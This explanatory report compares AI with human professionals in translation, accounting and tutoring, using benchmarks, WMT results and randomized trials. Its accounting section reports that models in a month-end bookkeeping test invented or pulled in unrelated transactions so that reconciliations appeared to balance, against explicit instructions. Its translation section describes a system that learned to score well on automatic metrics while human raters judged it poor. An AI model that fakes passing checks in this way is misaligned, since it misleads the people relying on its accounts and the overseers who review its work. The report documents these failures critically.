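The "Kaution" problem is easy for people because they know what leases are for. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) argues from a similar case. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Any reader of English picks the enclosure, but Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would enable a computer to do so.

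The standard reply at the time was that a machine could look at more of the surrounding words, but Bar-Hillel answered that these don't contain the missing information. Readers choose the correct meaning because they know how big toy boxes, playpens and fountain pens are, which a story about a toy box wouldn't state. When colleagues suggested giving the machine this knowledge, he replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know endlessly many facts because they infer them as needed. For example, someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine, ten or eleven, without having stored any of these facts.

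In 1960, Bar-Hillel also warned against the "80% fallacy", the belief that a program that resolves most ambiguities has done most of the work. He argued that the remaining fifth would take many times the effort of the rest and that a few per cent could never be resolved, so a machine would always need a human post-editor to match a qualified translator. Bar-Hillel (1962) went further, saying it seemed quite certain that autonomous machine translation "will never approach" the quality of qualified humans, even on scientific texts.

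Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge of the world, but wrong that a machine couldn't have it. The first claim was an early form of the idea that some tasks are "AI-complete", or as hard as human-level AI itself. By learning to predict enormous amounts of text, a language model picks up a good deal of what the writers knew, including roughly how big toy boxes are, without anyone having to compile the encyclopedia or write down the rules of inference. Today's models translate his sentence correctly, but this is weak evidence, because people have discussed it in print for over sixty years and those discussions are probably in the training data. Scoring the models' translations of new texts gives better evidence.

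### How raters score a translation

The most detailed method in common use is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A rater marks each error in a translation, assigns it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and calls it major or minor. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, give the standard formula:

score = 5 × (number of major errors) + (number of minor errors)

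A lower score is better. Suppose a correct translation of two sentences from the lease reads: "The tenant shall pay the deposit by 3 May. The landlord may enter the flat only by arrangement." Here are two worse versions.

- Version A: "The tenant shall pay the deposit until 3 May. The landlord may enter the flat by arrangement."
- Version B: "The renter shall pay the deposit till the 3 May. The landlord may go in the flat only by arrangement."

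In A, "until" is a minor error, since most readers will guess its meaning. The missing "only" is a major one, because the landlord's visits are no longer clearly restricted. A scores 5 + 1 = 6. B has four minor errors ("renter", "till", "the 3 May", "go in") and scores 4. So B wins with the lower score, although A reads better. A stricter rater who thought "until" might cost the tenant money would call it major and give A a 10. The weight of five for a major error is also only a convention.

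WMT mostly uses a quicker method, Error Span Annotation (ESA). Raters mark major and minor errors without categorizing them, then give the passage an overall score from 0 to 100.

Both methods depend on raters who take their time. In WMT's 2024 campaign, the median rater using ESA spent 34 seconds on each system's translation of a passage. Popov and colleagues had professional translators re-examine English–Russian translations from that campaign without time pressure. The translators took a median of 6.3 minutes and found 4.66 errors per passage, compared with 0.65 found by the original raters.

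The slower reading hurt the human translation more than the machine translations. Of eight translations, the human one had the best error score with the hurried raters but came third with the careful ones, behind a system from the dubbing company Dubformer and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. The human and Dubformer were practically level on the experts' overall scores for accuracy and fluency combined, at 83.9 each. Popov and colleagues think the best machines may have passed human translators in accuracy while still trailing in fluency.

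Automatic scores cost less than human ratings and are much less trustworthy. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic scores for every language pair but one, while human raters put it considerably lower. Its developers had used similar automatic scores as a training signal, so it had learned in part to produce translations that score well on such metrics. The worst case was Egyptian Arabic, where it ranked first on automatic scores but human raters gave it 3 out of 100. Systems often wrote standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety required, and a metric can easily miss that error if its input doesn't specify the expected language.

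Metrics also have trouble with names. Many compare a translation with a human one, called the reference. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) changed the names in references, for example replacing a little-known painter with Picasso. A good metric should score a translation higher against the correct reference than against the altered one. A widely used metric that counts shared letter sequences did the opposite 98% of the time, and the best of the newer metrics did so 23% of the time.

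### The parity claim of 2018

Scoring sentences one at a time also makes machine translation look better than it is. The German word "Kaution" can be translated as "deposit" or "security", but using both for the same thing in one document is a mistake, and a rater who sees each sentence alone can't catch it.

In 2018, researchers disputed whether machine translation had matched human translation. That March, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft published *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. They defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the scores that people gave to machine and human translations. Microsoft's system reached parity when bilingual crowd workers scored isolated sentences.

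Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk replied the same year in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They asked professional translators to choose between Microsoft's machine translation and a human one, and showed them either single sentences or whole articles. The professionals judged which version better conveyed the meaning of the Chinese. With single sentences, they chose the machine translation 50% of the time and the human one 41%, a difference small enough to be chance. With whole articles, they chose the machine translation 37% of the time and the human one 52%. They preferred the human translation for fluency in both cases.

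Other critics pointed out that about half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier to translate back.

The critics were right that the claim was premature, and WMT's tests now address both objections. The organisers use only texts originally written in the source language, and raters see passages in the context of their documents, so machines' good results on today's tests are no longer due to those two flaws.

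### Machines against professionals at WMT

Machine translations began to outrank human ones soon afterwards. Kim and colleagues found that in WMT's MQM campaigns, the human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Raters marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the human passages, depending on the language pair.

The organisers made the 2025 competition harder on purpose. It had 60 systems, and people rated translations in 16 language pairs, with texts that included news, social media posts, fiction and the speech in online videos. For news, social media and speech, the organisers used software to select the documents that would be hardest for machines to translate. Professional agencies supplied human translations for 15 of the 16 pairs, and raters scored them the same way as the machine translations. The human translation came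 first alone in five pairs and tied for first in one, and the best machine translation ranked above it in the other nine.

The table gives the results for the 13 of these pairs that raters scored from 0 to 100.

| Language pair | Human | Best machine | Machine's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | −9.9 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | −4.3 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | −3.4 |
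| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | −1.5 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 2.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | 2.8 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 3.0 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 4.2 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 5.5 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 6.3 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 7.9 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 12.9 |

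Taking the best of nearly twenty machines in each row is only slightly unfair to the human, because one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was the best in 11 of the 13 rows.

The human baseline is harder to interpret. Different agencies translated into different languages, and Kocmi and colleagues note that the translations weren't necessarily checked as carefully as a sworn or published translation would be. The organisers used AI judges to check the human translations, and the Russian ones got the lowest marks. So the 13-point gap for Russian is probably due as much to a weak human translation as to a strong machine one. In 2025 the machines beat ordinary agency work on difficult texts, which is representative of a lot of paid translation but not of the best.

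WMT's 2026 competition covered 23 translation directions, according to *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026). The organisers also planned to include instructions about glossaries, formality and style, which would bring the test closer to a real translation brief (WMT, 2026). They planned to have people compare the output of every system, not only those that did well on automatic scores.

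*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports an AI judge's ranking of the 2026 entries. Machine drafts corrected by people came first or second in every language pair they entered, with an average rank of 1.3. Translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3, in the middle of the table. The AI judge may simply favour polished text, but the result is close to Bar-Hillel's 1960 recommendation to pair a machine with a human post-editor. The organisers seem to have reached a similar view of quality. For a related WMT task on scoring, any reference translations were to be machine output that people had corrected or software had selected (WMT calls some of these "pseudo-references").

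Newer models do better still, if AI judges are reliable. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent's Hunyuan team, 2026) tested late-2026 models on most of the WMT26 test and scored them out of 100. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 92.6, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 89.5 and the commercial service Microsoft Translator 66.5. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also one of the two judges. It had the highest average on this scale across all of the team's general translation tests, but it came fourth on a second scale, where an OpenAI model was the judge.

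Human judges may not be able to decide such close comparisons either. The same team asked ten professional annotators to score Chinese–English translations, then checked how often each agreed with a panel of experts on which of two translations was better. The annotators averaged 55% agreement, and the AI judges reached 60%.

### Fiction, contracts and small languages

*Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (Bar-Hillel, 1954) lists what a translator of novels needs, including knowledge of the author's life and culture, imagination and "some original creative ability". Surprisingly, machine translations of fiction scored higher in 2025 than those of any other type of text. The best systems reached 98 out of 100 for English stories translated into Chinese and Japanese.

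Those scores are weaker evidence of translation ability than they seem. The English source was amateur fiction from a fan site, and the organisers hadn't selected it for difficulty. More importantly, raters were looking for errors, and a translation can be free of errors and still be dull. In an additional study of the English–Serbian results, an experienced annotator marked exceptionally natural and idiomatic passages as well as errors. These idiomatic passages made up about 4% of the words in the human translation, about 3.5% in Gemini's and 1% or less in most other systems'. GemTrans, a mid-ranked system, had the most, at nearly 6%, but it also made many grammatical mistakes. The study had only one annotator and 40 documents, so its evidence is weak, but it suggests that flair and correctness are separate abilities and that machines have some flair.

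The publishing industry is already adopting AI translation without better measurements of its quality. By May 2026, Amazon had launched a service that lets self-published authors translate their books with AI, according to Machine Translate's *The machine translation newsletter* (2026). Most of those authors could probably never have paid a human translator.

Legal translation depends more on accuracy than on style, because one missing "only" can decide a lawsuit. Average scores are a poor measure of such rare, expensive errors. When the Hunyuan team examined 5,000 real-world translations by its previous model, 56% had at least one accuracy problem and 21% left something out or added something. The new model cut the share with mistranslations by 43% and the share with omissions or additions by 74%, but that would still leave about one translation in twenty with something missing or added.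 (These are small, cheap models, and the best ones may do better.) Terminology is also difficult, since a legal term belongs to a legal system as well as to a language. The main finding of WMT's 2026 terminology task, according to the subtitle listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, is that the hard part is finding the terms, not using them. A model also can't sign a sworn translation, so a human has to check it, or at least take responsibility for it.

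Machine translation used to fail for languages with little text online, and it still fails for some of them. Gemini scored higher than the human translation into Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal. It also scored slightly higher for Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, but both Maasai scores were under 10 out of 100, and systems often produced Swahili instead. The four Maasai raters barely agreed, and such a low score for a professional translation suggests a problem with the translation, the rating or both.

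AI judges' scores for small languages call for even more caution. On the Hunyuan team's two scales, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 95 and 92 for translation between English and about thirty other languages, most of them widely used. For translation between Mandarin and either Cantonese or minority languages such as Tibetan and Uyghur, it scored 92 on one scale and 72 on the other. At least one set of judges may be too weak in those languages to grade the translations.

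There is less evidence about interpreting. Speech was the hardest material in the 2025 competition, probably because systems relied on automatic transcripts that already contained mistakes. OpenAI has since launched GPT-Realtime-Translate, a model for live translation. But WMT's speech test lets a system process the whole recording before it answers, which a simultaneous interpreter can't do.

### What happened to translators' jobs and pay

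If machines match ordinary agency work, translators should be losing some of it. *Lost in Translation* (2025), by the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes, is the best-known attempt to measure this. It compares 695 local labour markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023, using Google search data to estimate how much people in each place used Google Translate. Where use rose by one percentage point more, translator employment grew by about 0.7 percentage points less. Nationally, that amounts to roughly 28,000 translator jobs that would otherwise have been created.

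The 28,000 jobs are ones that never appeared, not translators who were dismissed. The estimate also depends on comparing places, which is awkward for translation because clients send the work anywhere. If firms in Boston turn to Google Translate and stop hiring a freelancer in Texas, the loss shows up in Texas, which would tend to hide the effect. But places where people search for Google Translate a lot may differ in other ways that matter to translators, such as immigration. Nearly all of the period studied came before ChatGPT, so the estimate mostly reflects a much weaker technology than translators now face.

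Later evidence on how AI has affected translators is mixed. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. People who had lost work may have been more likely to respond, and the society's members are more likely than most translators to work on books. In official US statistics, however, the median wage of interpreters and translators rose from $57,090 in May 2023 to $59,440 in May 2024, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of jobs to grow by 2% between 2024 and 2034.

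Both can be true because the official wage figures leave out the self-employed, including freelancers who translate documents, the most exposed group. The figures also combine translators with interpreters, many of whom have to work in person in hospitals, schools and courts.

Freelancers can also lose income without losing clients. Agencies increasingly send them machine drafts to correct, and usually pay less per word for this work. A translator who used to do 2,500 words a day at 12 cents a word earned $300. At 6 cents for post-editing, she has to correct 5,000 words a day to earn the same (these rates are invented, but such discounts are common). She may manage that if the drafts are good, but she'll be handling twice as many words for the same income, and other translators will have less work unless clients order twice as much translation.

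## Accounting

Accounting is easier to check than translation, because many of its answers are numbers and separate records of the same payment have to agree. But mistakes in accounting can do more harm. A reader can still understand a translated lease that has a clumsy sentence, whereas a wrong figure in March's accounts carries over into April's.

### Closing the books for a month

At the end of each month, a company closes its books, which means working out what it earned, spent, owned and owed up to that date. Suppose a small firm sells scheduling software to dentists and has about 1,000 transactions a month. To close March, its accountant collects bank statements, supplier invoices, payroll reports and new contracts, and follows up with anyone who hasn't sent theirs.

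She then assigns each transaction to an account, a category such as "travel" or "hosting". The payee's name often isn't enough to determine the account. An Uber fare is travel if a salesperson took it to a meeting, but it may be a cost of providing the service if a technician took it to a customer. Next she reconciles the ledger (the firm's own record) with the bank's record and explains every difference.

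When an accountant closes a firm's books for March, some of the month's costs won't be in the bank statement. If the firm's lawyers worked in March but will bill in April, she makes an accrual by estimating the bill, say $4,000, and recording it as a March expense and a debt. Then she prepares the financial statements and compares them with the budget and the month before. If hosting costs have doubled, she has to find out whether the firm gained customers or paid an invoice twice. Somebody senior then reviews the accounts and signs them off.

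Accounting at large companies involves more steps. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes AI agents for several of them, including matching invoices between subsidiaries and resolving differences between the goods a company received and what it was billed for.

### Rules, judgement and audit

Dudley Gould, writing for the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, argues that most accounting is "calculator work" that needs certainty rather than probability. He is right about much of the work of closing the books. For example, it takes no judgment to work out that a customer who pays $12,000 for a year's subscription brings in $1,000 of revenue a month.

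Suppose a software firm charges a dentist $24,000 for a year of software starting on 1 October, plus installation, which its staff finish that month. If installation is a separate service worth $6,000, the firm has earned $10,500 by the end of December. If the software and installation count as one service, it has earned $6,000. Accounting standards list what to consider, but someone has to decide whether the installation is a separate service.

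Impairment, the writing down of an asset that has lost value, depends on forecasts. A business that will earn $200,000 a year forever is worth $2 million at a discount rate of 10% and about $1.67 million at 12%, so two reasonable accountants who chose different rates could differ by about $330,000. Accountants also have to judge whether an error is material, meaning big enough to change the decision of someone relying on the accounts, such as a lender. Auditors often start from a threshold of about 5% of pre-tax profit, but a much smaller error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit.

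Auditing is a separate job, done by people independent of the company. They confirm balances with the bank, count stock and trace a sample of entries back to the invoices. Then they give an opinion on whether the accounts are free of material errors, for lenders and shareholders who can't inspect the books themselves.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a process has 100 steps, each using the result of the one before, and a worker gets each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody catches any, the chance of finishing without one is

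0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

The worker would have to get each step right about 99.95% of the time to produce an error-free result 95% of the time. Checking is often the easier way to improve. If a check after each step catches nine errors in ten, the 99% worker produces an error-free result about 90% of the time.

Classification errors don't usually cause other errors, but they accumulate. At the dentists' software firm, a 1% error rate on 1,000 entries a month leaves 120 wrong entries after a year if nobody corrects them. Whether they are material depends on the amounts involved, so a single misfiled contract may matter even if 120 misfiled taxi fares probably don't.

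Reconciliation catches some errors. Here is the firm's cash at the end of March:

| | Bank's record | Firm's ledger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balance | $50,000 | $49,100 |
| Cheque the supplier hasn't cashed | −$1,200 | |
| Bank fee missing from the ledger | | −$30 |
| Adjusted balance | $48,800 | $49,070 |

The two sides still differ by $270. That number is divisible by nine, a classic sign of swapped digits, and the accountant soon finds a $630 payment that she recorded as $360. If she had recorded the right amount in the wrong expense account, she wouldn't have found the error this way, because the cash balance would have been correct.

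She could also remove the $270 difference by recording it as "miscellaneous expenses", which accountants call a plug. Her cash balance would then match the bank's, but profit would be $270 too low and the ledger would still show $270 owed to the supplier, which the firm may pay again in April. Nobody would have a reason to look for the error, because the reconciliation would look perfect.

### Tests on company books

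AI passed professional accounting exams well before it could do the work. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) report in *APEX-Accounting* that GPT-4 averaged 85.1% across four sets of these exams in 2023. Davis's warning about exams written for people applies here, because exam candidates never have to deal with their own mistakes from the previous month.

AccountingBench (2025) tested whether AI models could close a real software company's books month after month, using a year of its records. Penrose, which ran the test, is a vendor in the accounting market and so not a neutral judge. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes the results. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of those of a human certified public accountant (CPA). Later they were off by more than 15%, or about half a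 million dollars. Errors at the first month's rate would have kept the totals within roughly 1%, so the later months must have been much worse. The models sometimes recorded transactions before they had understood the source data, and then couldn't correct the resulting errors.

The models nevertheless kept passing the reconciliation checks. According to Penrose, quoted on frontpage, a mirror of the programmers' forum Hacker News, they invented transactions or pulled in unrelated ones to make the numbers agree, even though Penrose had explicitly told them not to. Poor arithmetic doesn't excuse this, since the models could write and run their own code. Nobody seems to have published a rerun with 2026 models.

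AI models have become better at classifying transactions, the most repetitive step. In January 2026 the software vendor Digits found that no general-purpose model correctly classified more than 73% of 17,792 transactions from more than 100 small businesses. At that rate, a model would make at least 270 wrong entries a month at the dentists' software firm. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reports that the best general-purpose models did better than outsourced accountants on a different set of 2,000 transactions. Another vendor, DualEntry, got over 90% accuracy on both classification and journal entries, but much lower accuracy on the month-end close, according to ERP News. Both vendors sell alternatives to general-purpose models, and their tests differ in difficulty, so the overall improvement is more informative than any one number.

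Work that combines several steps is harder. *FINCH* (2025) uses messy spreadsheets from real companies, and GPT-5.1 Pro completed 38.4% of its 172 workflows. Benchek and colleagues' test, from July 2026, has 160 tasks set in ten fictional companies, each frozen at a month-end. Their employer, Mercor, built it with Ramp, a finance company that has its own accounting agent. Accountants wrote the tasks and about 14 pass-or-fail criteria for each. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. Its lowest score was 51%, on accruals and supporting schedules.

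Work that meets half of the criteria is worth less than half as much as work that meets them all, because someone still has to find out which half it meets. Benchek and colleagues therefore ran each model eight times on every task. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got 21.5% of tasks completely right at least once, but no model got more than 2.6% right all eight times. The experts' reference answers define a perfect score, and ordinary accountants might well fall short of it too.

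Most failures of the top three models were in reasoning. In a typical case from Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, a model finds a discrepancy early on but leaves it out of the final journal entry. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* now reports a top score of 71.5%, but on 100 tasks instead of 160, so some of the gain may come from the choice of tasks.

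### Tests on tax returns

Preparing a tax return involves collecting documents, entering the information and calculating the tax. *TaxCalcBench* (2025), by Bock, Molisee and colleagues at the tax software company Column Tax, tested only the calculation, using 51 fairly simple federal returns for invented US taxpayers. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 81% of the checked lines right, but it got every checked line right on only 32% of returns. If the errors were independent, even a return with ten checked lines would be fully correct only 12% of the time. The errors came in clusters because one wrong figure makes the lines that depend on it wrong too.

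Some errors were tiny. For a head of household with $26,000 of taxable income, Claude Opus 4 applied the tax rates and got $2,789 instead of $2,792. The IRS requires people with incomes under $100,000 to use a printed table, which gives the same tax for all incomes between $26,000 and $26,050. Allowing errors of up to $5 a line raised Gemini's score to 52%.

*Law and Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on returns for the 2025 tax year. GPT-6 got 38% completely right, and 66% when it could search the web. Congress had changed some of the rules for 2025, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The gain from searching suggests that some of GPT-6's errors came from not knowing the current rules.

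GPT-6 did far better when it wrote a program to calculate the tax. It turned the forms and instructions into code, ran the code on sample returns with known answers, and fixed the errors. The finished program got 100% of a separate set of returns right. (The percentages imply 50 returns for the direct method and 40 for the program, not the 51 that Han and colleagues state, so the two sets may differ.) This fits Gould's point about calculator work, although here the AI wrote the program that did the calculating.

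Errors in a program are also easier to find than random slips, because they recur. GPT-5.5's program for 2024 had a faulty formula on the refund line, so every return with a refund due was wrong. Only 35% of its returns were correct, though 91% of the boxes were. Once somebody corrects such a formula, it is right for every taxpayer. Human programmers make these mistakes too. When Han and colleagues compared 50 formulas by Claude Opus 5.5 with a human-written version, they found six errors in the AI's formulas and one in the human's. The test returns exercised only about 73% of the branches in the tax rules, so even a perfect score would leave some unusual cases untested.

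Clients also arrive with incomplete information. In a test by Columbia DAPLab, a university research group, the AI can get some facts only by asking a simulated taxpayer, who answers only what it asks. Claude Opus 5.5 got every checked field right in 64% of cases. On US corporate tax, the top score for calculations in Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) was 88%, but no model scored above 74% on working out which rules and rulings apply.

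### Accountants who use AI

Accountants have been using AI for parts of the job. In *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) worked with a vendor of AI accounting software to survey 277 accountants and analyse hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized companies. Heavy users of AI spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about three and a half hours less in a 40-hour week, and more on clients and checking. AI users reported 21% more billable hours, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI’s impact on CPAs*.

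Companies whose accountants used AI closed their books 7.5 days sooner, 14.1 days after month-end instead of 21.6, according to the blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025). AI users also supported 55% more clients a week, but the number of different clients wasn't significantly higher (CFO Brew, 2025), so they may have been serving the same clients more often.

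The evidence on quality is thinner. AI users' ledgers had 12% more categories, but a more detailed ledger isn't necessarily more accurate. A small pilot experiment provides more convincing evidence. Accountants whom Choi and Xie randomly assigned to work with AI classified transactions faster and more accurately. It is uncertain whether AI caused the other results, because the companies had chosen to use it, and a well-run company might both adopt new software and close its books early. Choi and Xie acknowledge the problem and planned a larger experiment with about 300 accountants.

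Experienced accountants gained the most. They used AI more than junior staff did for classifying transactions and less for accruals, which made sense given the test results. According to Stanford GSB, they also stepped in when the software reported low confidence, while junior staff more often accepted its answer. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* notes that 62% of the accountants surveyed worried about errors in AI-generated reports.

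### Who signs

The law reserves only some of this work for people. In the United States, anyone may keep a company's books. Paid tax preparers must sign the returns they prepare, and the IRS can fine them for taking unreasonable positions, but federal law doesn't require them to be CPAs. Millions of taxpayers use software instead of an accountant and sign their own returns under penalty of perjury.

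Only licensed CPAs and their firms can issue an audit opinion, and they can lose their licences or be sued if they do the work carelessly. At public companies, the chief executive and chief financial officer must also personally certify the accounts, and can go to prison if they knowingly certify false ones. An AI can't hold a licence, pay damages or go to prison, so it couldn't sign an audit opinion or certify accounts even if it never made a mistake.

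That only narrowly limits what an AI is permitted to do, because the person who signs has to check the work but doesn't have to do it. If one accountant signs for 20 firms like the dentists' software company, reading all 20,000 monthly entries at 30 seconds each would take her 167 hours, roughly a full month's work. If she instead checks a random 100 of a firm's 1,000 entries, and ten of the 1,000 are wrong, her sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one error. Riccoboni (2026) argues in *The Work Between the Systems* that AI in the close needs a reviewer and a record. A record lets the reviewer go straight to the estimates, the low-confidence entries and anything that resembles a plug.

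Audits are still hard to automate partly because of the abilities they require. An auditor may have to walk round a warehouse, or notice that a manager's story has changed since last year. The other barriers are legal, and governments could remove them by letting a company vouch for an AI's audit and pay for its mistakes, much as audit firms pay for their partners' mistakes. Governments would presumably want evidence of reliability first, which is lacking for a model that succeeds on all eight of its attempts at fewer than 3% of month-end tasks.

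## Teaching

The results of teaching are hard to measure because they lie in what students can later do without the teacher, rather than in a finished product such as a translation or a set of accounts. A student who answers every question correctly while working with a tutor may have learned a lot, or the tutor may have done most of the thinking.

### What tutors and teachers do

Suppose a twelve-year-old writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. His teacher first has to find out what he knows. He has probably added the tops and bottoms separately, so he may not think of a fraction as a single number. A pupil who wrote 4/6 more likely converted both fractions to sixths correctly and then slipped when adding 3 and 2, so she only needs to check her work.

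The teacher then chooses a next step. She might ask the first pupil whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2. It's less, so by his method adding a third has made the number smaller. Once he sees the problem, she can explain common denominators and set some practice, preferably with sums where his old method gives an absurd answer. She gives him feedback and decides how long to let him struggle before she helps. She also has to keep him working, though he may not want to.

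A private tutor does all of this too, but a classroom teacher does it for perhaps 28 pupils at once. Nine may have made the same mistake while six have finished and two are fighting. She can't talk to them all individually, so she has to decide whether to stop the whole class. Tutors and teachers judge informally what pupils have learned, to decide what to teach next, but a teacher also gives marks that go to parents or count towards a qualification. She is also responsible for the children's safety. Most trials of AI teaching cover only the work that tutors and teachers share.

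### Effect sizes and Bloom's two sigmas

Trials use different tests, so researchers compare them by effect size, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose pupils with a tutor average 65 on a test, pupils without one average 60, and the standard deviation is 20:

effect size = (65 − 60) ÷ 20 = 0.25 SD

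If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.25 is enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. A five-point gain gives that effect size when the standard deviation is 20, but it would give 0.5 in a group of similar pupils whose scores had a standard deviation of 10. Tests that cover only the material just taught also tend to give larger effects than broad ones. So an effect size of 0.5 in one trial doesn't necessarily mean that pupils learned more than in a trial with an effect size of 0.25.

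In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils with one-to-one tutors scored about two standard deviations higher than pupils in ordinary classes, so the average tutored pupil did better than about 98% of pupils in an ordinary class. Bloom called this the "2 sigma problem" (sigma is the symbol for standard deviation), because no school system could afford a tutor for every child. His evidence came mainly from short experiments by two of his doctoral students, who tested pupils on the topic they had just studied. Papers such as *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem* still measure AI against his figure.

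Later trials found effects much smaller than 2 SD. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, put the average effect of human tutoring programmes at about 0.3 SD. That is still among the largest effects of anything schools have tried. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, cite a median of 0.10 SD for school trials of all kinds. An AI that taught as well as a typical human tutor would therefore have an effect of about 0.3 SD.

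### AI tutors in short trials

The largest effects for an AI tutor come from Harvard. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, taught 194 physics undergraduates two topics in consecutive weeks. Half of the students used an AI tutor for the first topic while the others went to class, and they swapped for the second. Tests immediately afterwards showed that students learned about twice as much with the AI tutor, a difference of 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations. They typically spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with 60 in class.

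The class was a strong comparison, since its students worked on problems together and got feedback from an experienced instructor. But that instructor also supplied much of the AI's teaching. According to the public broadcaster KQED, Kestin gave the AI the activities and feedback notes he planned to use in class, and told it to have students attempt a problem before it revealed the answer. So the trial mostly shows the value of delivering one good lesson to each student individually. It covered two lessons at a university whose students are unusually good at studying.

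*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with pupils who had far fewer advantages. The trial tested an after-school English programme in Edo State, Nigeria, in mid-2024. Pupils in the programme used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot then built on GPT-4, in 12 sessions over six weeks. The trial had about 800 first-year senior secondary pupils, and the programme raised English scores by 0.23 SD compared with pupils who weren't in it. The more widely quoted figure of 0.31 SD is for a test that also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI.

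Jaiyeola, in *AI seen reducing students' two-year work to six weeks*, reports the gain as equal to 1.5 to 2 years of schooling. If that refers to the 0.31 SD, an ordinary school year there adds only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD, so the comparison reflects how little pupils normally learn in a year as much as it reflects the AI's effect. The control pupils also had no extra lessons, and twelve additional English sessions with a human teacher might have helped as much or more.

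*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes a British trial that compared AI with human tutors. The trial lasted seven weeks and involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. Eedi runs a maths practice platform, and LearnLM was a Google model trained for teaching. When pupils got the first question of a unit wrong, those in the control group received a written hint, and the others got a text chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM, chosen at random each time. A human tutor checked every message from LearnLM before the pupil saw it.

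| Share of pupils who answered correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later attempt in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The AI led by 5.5 points on the next unit, but the plausible range runs from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 ahead, so it's safer to say that the supervised AI did about as well as the human tutors. The supervisors sent 76.4% of its messages with at most a character or two changed, and a later review found five factual errors in 3,617 messages.

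About 44% of the tutors' other edits changed the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after a pupil had lost patience. One tutor said it would try to "dig a little deeper" with a child who had the answer and wanted to go. Another fifth changed the tone. LearnLM also didn't have to diagnose pupils' misconceptions, one of the harder parts of the job, because Eedi's platform supplied the misconception behind each wrong answer.

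By 2026 AI could teach adults without a supervisor. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani et al., 2026) tested 2,383 people, mostly students, on questions like those in the GRE, an American exam for graduate school applicants. Participants took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, then took a second test. The AI groups improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, which is fewer than two extra correct answers out of 27. People taught by human tutors improved by 0.6 points more than the AI groups, a difference small enough for the researchers to call the two kinds of tutor equivalent overall, though not on the verbal questions alone.

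The cheapest model, Gemma 4 31B, cost about 7 cents a session, against $75 for a human tutor. The team classed it, too, as equivalent to a human tutor, but the standard was lenient. The test only had to rule out a shortfall of more than about 4 points, and human tutoring raised scores by only about 7 points more than watching videos did. The published costs imply that scores rose by about 13 points with Gemma and 16 with a human, so Gemma may still be good value. The trial had no group that practised alone for an hour, so some of the benefit may have come from practice.

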